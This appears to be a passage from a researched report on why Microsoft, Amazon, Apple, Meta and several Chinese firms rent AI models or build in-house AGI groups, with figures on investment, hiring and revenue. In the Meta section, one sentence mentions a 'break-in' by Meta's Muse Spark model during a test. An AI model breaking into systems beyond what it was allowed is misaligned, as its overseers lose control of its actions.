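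The product work is meant to save money, which a company can do without getting any closer to superintelligence. Microsoft doesn't pay royalties to use OpenAI's models, but it still pays for the computers that run them, and a small model may do a routine task nearly as well. Nadella told investors in July that one of Microsoft's small programming models was about as good as GPT-5.6 at the most common Excel tasks and cost much less to run. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that he added that "every model is replaceable" (translated from Portuguese).

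Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. In *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, Corden (2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that around 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft could build models good enough to replace every OpenAI model in its products and still lose a great deal of revenue if OpenAI stopped renting its computers.

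### Amazon pays for several approaches at once

Amazon named a group after AGI two years before Microsoft announced its superintelligence team. In the summer of 2023 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, in charge of the new group, which would build the company's most ambitious language models. ChatGPT had made Alexa look old-fashioned, and customers of Amazon's cloud business wanted language models to use in their own software. The group released its main models, Nova, in December 2024, and Amazon promoted their speed and low price.

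Amazon invested in an outside developer before releasing its own Nova models. In September 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and in November 2024 it promised another $4 billion. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and began to train models on chips that Amazon had designed. Some of the investment therefore returned to Amazon as payment for cloud computing, and Anthropic's demands as a customer helped Amazon improve its chips. When Amazon relaunched Alexa in 2025, the assistant used Anthropic's models as well as Nova, even though Alexa's former head scientist ran Amazon's AGI organisation.

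Amazon then hired people from start-ups. In June 2024 it hired David Luan, the head of Adept, along with his co-founders and much of the staff. Adept developed AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software by clicking and typing as a person would. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence to Adept's technology, and US competition officials asked for details of the deal. In August 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a robotics company, on similar terms.

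In December 2024, Amazon announced a new AGI laboratory in San Francisco, led by Luan. Its distance from headquarters and its start-up staff gave it some protection from the rest of the company. But it worked on agents, which have obvious commercial uses, and in March 2025 it released an early version of an agent that operates a web browser. The laboratory looks like a compromise between long-term research and Google's hybrid model.

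In December 2025 Jassy combined the AGI organisation with the teams that design Amazon's chips and work on quantum computers. He put it all under Peter DeSantis, who had spent years building Amazon's cloud business. Prasad left the company, and Pieter Abbeel, one of the Covariant founders, took over research on the most advanced models. The new structure suits Amazon's cloud business, but it puts AGI research under a manager with several other jobs.

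The following year Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, more than six times what it had promised Anthropic by the end of 2024. Microsoft complained about the related cloud deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Scott had worried eight years earlier that OpenAI would go to Amazon, but by the time it did, Microsoft had its own models to fall back on.

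Amazon's cloud customers want a choice of models, and Amazon would lose most if the best developers used only other companies' computers. Investing in a developer guards against that more directly than running its own AGI group, which might never produce the best model. Amazon's investments therefore need not mean that it lacks confidence in its own AGI organisation.

### Apple's case for staying out

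Apple has never announced an AGI group. Its AI researchers train models small enough to run on a phone, but for harder questions it turned to other companies. In June 2024 it announced that its assistant, Siri, would be able to pass requests to ChatGPT. It also promised a much more capable Siri based on its own technology, but postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models.

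Press reports before the announcement put the price at about $1 billion a year, a little over three days of Apple's profit. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. So Apple was already used to leaving an expensive technology to Google and profiting from its own control of the iPhone.

Apple's defenders argue that it doesn't need to own the best model, because people buy its phones for the whole product and competition among AI developers makes the models cheaper. Apple also has no large business renting out computers, so it would get less from a data centre full of AI chips than Microsoft or Amazon would. Apple's capital spending was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, roughly a seventh of what Alphabet spent in calendar 2025. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told employees in 2025 that Apple had rarely been first, and pointed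 to the personal computers and smartphones that came before its own.

Apple also prefers small models for privacy, because a model that runs on the phone doesn't have to send personal information anywhere. This helps explain what kind of AI Apple builds, but it doesn't rule out an AGI group, because researchers can work on general intelligence without customers' personal information.

Some Apple researchers have also questioned how well current AI systems reason. Their June 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models did well on small versions but failed completely once the puzzles became complex enough. Critics replied that some answers were too long for the models to write out and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The paper is weak evidence about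 Apple's strategy because a few researchers wrote it and companies don't usually base budgets on puzzle tests.

Apple's critics attribute its agreement with Google to a failure, since Apple had tried to build the new Siri itself and missed its own deadline. The head of its language model team left for Meta in July 2025, reportedly for a package worth more than $200 million, and several colleagues followed him. Cohen and Levinthal would predict that a company that loses such people may later find it hard to judge what its supplier is offering.

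Google also makes software for competing phones, so it could keep its best features for those. The iPhone itself may also be at risk. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who testified about falling searches in Safari, told the same court that people might not need an iPhone in ten years because of AI. He was defending Apple's payments from Google, so he had a reason to emphasise competition from AI. But if he was right, Apple is leaving other companies to develop the technology that could replace its main product.

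### When companies stop relying on a supplier

The table compares the three companies' main decisions.

| Company | Date | Trigger | Form | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2019 | Google's lead in language models | Investment in OpenAI in return for access to its technology | Licence until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | A new contract that let it pursue AGI | Its own superintelligence team | Supplies models for Microsoft's products |
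| Amazon | 2023 | ChatGPT and demand from cloud customers | Its own AGI organisation and a stake in Anthropic | AGI organisation combined with chip design; plan to invest in OpenAI |
| Amazon | 2024 | Competition to develop AI agents | Hiring of Adept's staff and a San Francisco laboratory | Agent research continued within the wider AGI organisation |
| Apple | 2024–2026 | ChatGPT, then delays to Siri | Link to ChatGPT, then an agreement to use Google's models | No announced AGI group |

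Microsoft began a serious effort to build its own models once it could no longer count on exclusive access to OpenAI's and its contract allowed it to pursue AGI. OpenAI could sell the same models to Amazon, compete for Microsoft's business customers and withhold its newest research. Price alone would not have been a good reason to build, since Microsoft had free use of some of the best models in the world, but it sold so much software that even a small saving on each answer could pay for a large research team.

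Amazon never switched cleanly between renting models and building its own, and Apple went from building to renting, so large companies do not always outgrow renting. A company can keep renting as long as several suppliers offer models of similar quality and none of them can take its customers. Apple is more vulnerable to losing customers to a supplier than to running out of alternative suppliers. It could replace Gemini with another developer's model, but that would not help much if people came to care more about the AI than about the phone it runs on.

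## Why did Meta, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance build in-house groups?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied mainly on its own AI researchers. So did three Chinese companies: Baidu, which runs a search engine; Alibaba, which runs online shopping and cloud computing businesses; and ByteDance, which created TikTok. All four had an AI laboratory by the end of 2017, five years before ChatGPT, but none then described it as an attempt to build AGI. Meta adopted that goal in 2024, and Alibaba and ByteDance announced the same goal in early 2025. Baidu's chief executive has been much more sceptical about AGI.

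### Facebook's laboratory

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was already using fairly simple machine learning to choose what people saw in their news feeds, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the newer neural networks. According to Columbia University's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, he hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain and then Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had invented the type of network that Hinton's students used to win the 2012 image-recognition contest. In December 2013 LeCun announced a laboratory with the long-term goal of "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" (Raeburn, 2013, *Facebook announces artificial intelligence plans*). *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) reported the more commercial aim of using Facebook's huge store of data.

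A commentary in The Conversation interpreted Facebook's laboratory as Zuckerberg's response to Google, which had begun using deep learning to search people's photos. Facebook put offices in California, New York and London so that researchers would hardly have to move. LeCun's office was a couple of blocks from his university. Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, which Google bought a few weeks later. If Hassabis had accepted Facebook's offer, the company might have relied less on LeCun's laboratory.

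LeCun's laboratory had its own researchers, who published freely, had some protection from deadlines and could spend time on work unrelated to the next product. But AGI was not its stated goal. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised.

### Why Zuckerberg adopted the goal

The laboratory released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of it and that breadth mattered most to him, so he was using AGI in its looser sense. He said Meta needed general intelligence for the products it wanted to build, and that many of the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems.

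That April, he explained the first reason to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Meta had thought programming was unimportant for its assistant because few people ask for code on WhatsApp. But training on code made the models better at reasoning about other subjects. A company that wants a good assistant may therefore need to work on skills its customers rarely ask for.

Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a supplier. In a July 2024 letter about why Meta gave its models away, he described his frustration at building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone. Renting a model from OpenAI or Google could have put Meta in the same position. Meta lost little revenue by giving its models away, since it didn't sell access to them.

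Meta already had many of the chips it needed for AI research, partly because of competition from ByteDance's TikTok. In 2022, Meta was losing users' attention to TikTok and ordered more chips to recommend short videos. Zuckerberg told Patel that he had doubled the order so that Meta would not be caught unprepared again.

### The superintelligence group

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Buying the whole company would probably have drawn more scrutiny, because US competition officials were already in court trying to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

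On 30 June Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". But only one part of the organisation, a new laboratory for the next generation of models, looks like a dedicated AGI group. The rest included Meta's product teams, its existing model teams and LeCun's old laboratory.

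*Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) described Meta's strategy as a bet on unlimited capital, top talent and computing power. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people could expect offers of that size. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg.

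Fifty people on Deitke's terms would cost about $3.1 billion a year. Meta's capital spending was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. If one researcher's idea made $72 billion of equipment 1% more productive, that idea would be worth about $720 million. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that a company spending hundreds of billions on computing should do whatever it takes to get the 50 to 70 best researchers.

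Meta has no large cloud business, so it has to recover most of this money through advertising. It told investors in July 2025 that its AI had increased purchases and other responses to advertisements by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta earned nearly $200 billion from advertising that year, so a lasting 5% gain in revenue would be worth about $10 billion a year. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about this kind of gain and saw superintelligence only as a means to it. But the improvements came from narrow AI systems that rank posts and advertisements, so they show that Meta can profit from AI research but are little evidence of whether it needs a superintelligence.

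In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. The next month Meta's shares fell by 11% in a day after it forecast still higher spending, though Zuckerberg's extra votes protect him from other shareholders.

The same disagreement arose inside the company. The *New York Times* reported in December 2025 that two of Zuckerberg's senior executives wanted Wang's researchers to use Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising, but Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Meta had cut about 600 AI jobs in October, including some in LeCun's old laboratory, but had spared the new laboratory. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, Axios reported. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which outside developers can download. Zuckerberg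 said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, a month after the company disclosed Muse Spark's break-in during a test.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He told the *Financial Times* that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4 and that the newcomers believed too strongly in language models. Since the reorganisation he had reported to Wang, who was less than half his age, and he also objected to taking instructions about his research.

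His technical objection begins with how a language model writes. It chooses one token at a time, and each choice becomes part of the text from which it chooses the next. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but models that reason at length often backtrack from wrong steps. They also answer many hard questions correctly using thousands of tokens, so either e must be very small or many of the errors must be recoverable.

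LeCun's second argument is that a young child takes in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. He concludes that people learn how the world works mostly from seeing and acting in it, and that text leaves much of this out. One objection is that much of what the eyes take in is repetition, so counting bytes overstates how much a child learns from it. LeCun regards the repetition as useful, because it gives a program patterns to learn from. Another objection is that people who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence.

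LeCun wants programs to learn a "world model", which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, so his design first turns the video into a simpler description and predicts only how that description will change. In June 2025 his colleagues at Meta presented a version, V-JEPA 2, that learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is useful evidence for the method in robotics, but moving objects is a long way from general intelligence.

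LeCun now raises money for work on world models, so he has a stake in the argument, but he was already arguing for them in 2022, when he worked for Meta. His departure and the job cuts left Meta more dependent on language models. Dropping weaker alternatives has saved Meta money if language models do lead to AGI, but if they don't, the company has lost some of the people best able to warn it.

### Baidu, the second search company

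Baidu most resembles Google because search advertising paid for its research. It lost the auction for Hinton's company in December 2012. In January 2013 its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, announced an Institute of Deep Learning that he would head. In 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, one of the founders of Google Brain, as chief scientist.

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory published early evidence for scaling laws, showing that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell along regular curves as they added training data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their better-known results two years later. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, had worked at Baidu. Baidu had a good laboratory, search profits, a founder with extra votes and some of the first evidence that larger experiments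 would produce better results, but it didn't announce an AGI programme.

Li's own doubts are a likely reason. He said in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to reach it, according to VietNamNet's *10 năm nữa sẽ có AI thông minh hơn con người*. He also complained that AI was advancing too slowly and said that Chinese companies concentrated on applications while Western ones pursued the most powerful models. The lack of a known route matters more than the ten-year wait, because Li would expect a research group to add little to Baidu's chance of building AGI. The wait alone would not rule out the research, since at a 12% discount rate a dollar received in ten years is worth 32 cents today, far more than one received on Silverstein's timescale of centuries.

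In November 2026 he said that Baidu would still develop more advanced large models and would also adapt models to particular applications, according to etnet's *百度發布兩款文心應用模型* (2026). Five days later he warned that most companies were not earning more from AI and that fears of a bubble could come true, as CNA's *Head of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks* reported.

Baidu changed its search engine quickly despite Li's doubts. In November 2025, he said that AI generated the vast majority of its search results and that no other search engine had changed so radically, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730. The table compares Baidu's advertising revenue with Google's search revenue. Baidu's 2026 figures come from Baidu (2026).

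| Third quarter | Baidu's online marketing, billion yuan | Change on a year earlier | Google's search revenue, billion dollars | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18.8 | −4% | 49.4 | +12% |
| 2025 | 15.3 | −18% | 56.6 | +15% |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −22% | 63.4 | +12% |

Baidu lost more than a third of this revenue in two years. An analyst at CCB International blamed AI answers for pushing out advertisements, according to etailment's *Baidu* (2026). Baidu attributed a 15% fall in its newer, AI-based advertising to a weak economy, changing competition and its decision to put users' experience ahead of short-term revenue.

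Baidu may have lost more advertising revenue to rivals than to its own AI answers. The Baidu app's monthly users fell by 15% in the year to September 2026, from 708 million to 604 million, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users by then, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). If revenue per user had stayed the same, Baidu's advertising revenue would also have fallen by 15%. It fell by 22%, which implies that revenue per user fell by about 9%. The loss of users therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the decline. This estimate is rough because Baidu also shows advertisements outside the app and some people may have left because they disliked the AI answers.

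Google's rising revenue therefore does not guarantee that a search company can add AI answers safely. Baidu faced both a popular chatbot and a weak advertising market, and it replaced more of its search page than Google did. But it might have lost even more users if it had changed more slowly. In the pre-emption model, this is the case where a rival has already launched and the incumbent can save only part of its old profit.

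In the process, Baidu also gained a business renting out AI computing. Revenue from it rose by 4 billion yuan in a year, more than the 3.4 billion Baidu lost in advertising. Still, Baidu's operating profit was only 2% of its revenue, and it spent 7% less on research and development than a year earlier. It had 277 billion yuan in cash and investments, so it did not have to make that cut. Its finance chief promised "a clear focus on investment returns". That policy makes sense for a company losing advertising revenue, but it makes it harder to fund research that may not earn money for ten years.

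### Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba's reasons are closer to Amazon's. In 2017 it promised about 100 billion yuan over three years for a research academy that covered many subjects besides AI. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" (Fortune, 2025). Four days later Alibaba (2025) said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Wu had said that this would exceed what it spent on these in the previous decade.

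He justified the goal by how much of the economy AGI could affect. According to EMEA Tribune's *Alibaba is going all in on trying to beat the US*, he said that AGI might achieve or replace 80% of human capabilities, that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, and that AGI could influence or even replace that half. The world produced about $110 trillion of goods and services in 2024, so half would be about $55 trillion. If Alibaba could keep a thousandth of that, it would earn $55 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of its three-year plan. But this estimate assumes today's wages, which AGI would push down.

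The cloud business is a better justification because it was already making money. Alibaba reported that the division's adjusted profit rose 33% in a year, partly because customers were buying more AI products. It also reported that developers had made more than 90,000 new versions of its Qwen models, many of which are free to download. Free models can attract customers to Alibaba's cloud, though users can also run Qwen on a competitor's computers.

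This business also competes with research for computers. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Qwen, said that American computing capacity might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that meeting demand used most of his team's capacity. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave another reason for caution in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He thought Chinese researchers could usually reproduce a method within months once someone had shown that it worked, but preferred safe problems to ones that might have no solution, such as lifelong learning. So a company may declare AGI its main goal while its researchers spend most of their time on proven methods.

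### ByteDance and the staff without targets

ByteDance opened an AI laboratory in 2016, but before 2023 only about 10 of the roughly 100 people in its language group worked on large language models. Most of the others worked on translation and product improvements, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. In 2023, after ChatGPT, ByteDance founded a separate team called Seed to develop its main models, and another team to build Doubao and other apps. Seed now has about 1,000 people.

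In January 2025 ByteDance added Seed Edge for long-term research. Its aim, according to ByteDance's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), is to make breakthroughs in general intelligence. Its five research subjects include reasoning, perception and ways of learning that might replace today's training methods. Each project gets its own computing resources. TechNode (2025) contrasts this with ByteDance's earlier strategy of developing models quickly with fewer resources.

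Most unusually, ByteDance's *Seed Edge* promises its staff longer evaluation periods and no half-yearly reviews. It also exempts them from objectives and key results, the system of measurable goals that appeared in Google's leaked papers of 2006. This addresses the problem March described, since a researcher without six-monthly targets has less reason to choose work that produces quick results. But somebody still has to decide which projects get computers, and an unsuccessful researcher may lose access to them instead of a bonus.

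Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's in-house group, Seed, explained the company's strategy in December 2026. 邓 and 张 (2026) report in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Seed's head answers directly to ByteDance's top management and that Seed's staff receive a separate kind of share. ByteDance has also refused to invest in any outside developer of general models, whereas Amazon backed two. ByteDance refused because Zhu thinks that only concentrated resources will allow the largest experiments.

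Zhu also said that Seed had decided against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), although it would have been the easiest way to release a good model within months. Once researchers mix a lot of distilled text into the later stages of training, they can no longer tell whether their own earlier work was any good. They also don't learn how the other laboratory made its data. Zhu's reasoning is close to Cohen and Levinthal's argument for absorptive capacity.

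Seed Edge has published a model called Ouro, which runs text through the same network layers several times to add computation without adding parameters. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. If those reports are right and OpenAI learned from Ouro, ByteDance has paid for research that helped a competitor.

Of the four companies' programmes, Seed Edge comes closest to a dedicated AGI group. But the evidence comes almost entirely from ByteDance, in a recruitment page and a talk at a scholarship event, both of which might attract new staff. ByteDance has not published how many people work in Seed Edge. Most of Seed works on current or forthcoming models, and Zhu admits that Seed is clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

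The programme also has the founder's support. In late 2023 Zhang Yiming, who stepped down as chief executive in 2021, began meeting frequently with AI researchers, including some who had not finished their doctorates. By September 2026 he was personally overseeing a model that generates interactive virtual worlds, and directing staff and computers to it, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). His interest can protect research from other managers, but also divert computers from projects that excite him less.

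### Shared and local reasons

All four companies acted when a rival had moved ahead. Facebook and Baidu founded their laboratories as Google was gathering deep learning specialists. ChatGPT prompted all four to work harder on language models, and Meta reorganised after Llama 4 fell short. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's at a much lower cost. According to *What is Doubao 2.0?* (Palat, 2026), this surprised ByteDance and Alibaba. The release may have influenced Alibaba's announcement a month later, but it can hardly explain Seed Edge, which ByteDance launched three days after DeepSeek's best-known model came out and must have planned earlier.

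The four companies also had enough customers to spread the cost of research over many uses. They needed people who already knew how to do the research. Facebook hired Ranzato from Google Brain, and in 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent almost 17 years at Google, to lead Seed's research on its main models. Baidu's Ng had also worked at Google, but left before Baidu hired him. Alibaba lost one of Qwen's technical leaders to ByteDance in 2024.

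Founder control is a less consistent explanation. Zuckerberg's extra votes help explain why Meta could keep raising its spending while its share price fell, and Zhang's interest helps explain Seed's standing inside ByteDance. But a founder's power makes a large bet possible only if the founder believes in it, and Li, who also has extra votes, remained doubtful about AGI. Alibaba declared AGI its goal under a chief executive without that kind of control.

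The three Chinese companies had a further reason to build in-house groups, because they could not count on access to the best American models. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. American export controls also limited the chips they could buy, which made their own research more difficult. They could still use other Chinese companies' models, and Baidu added DeepSeek's to its search engine in February 2025. Apple, which relies on ChatGPT and Gemini elsewhere, needed a local supplier for iPhones in China, and Alibaba's chairman confirmed that same month that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI.
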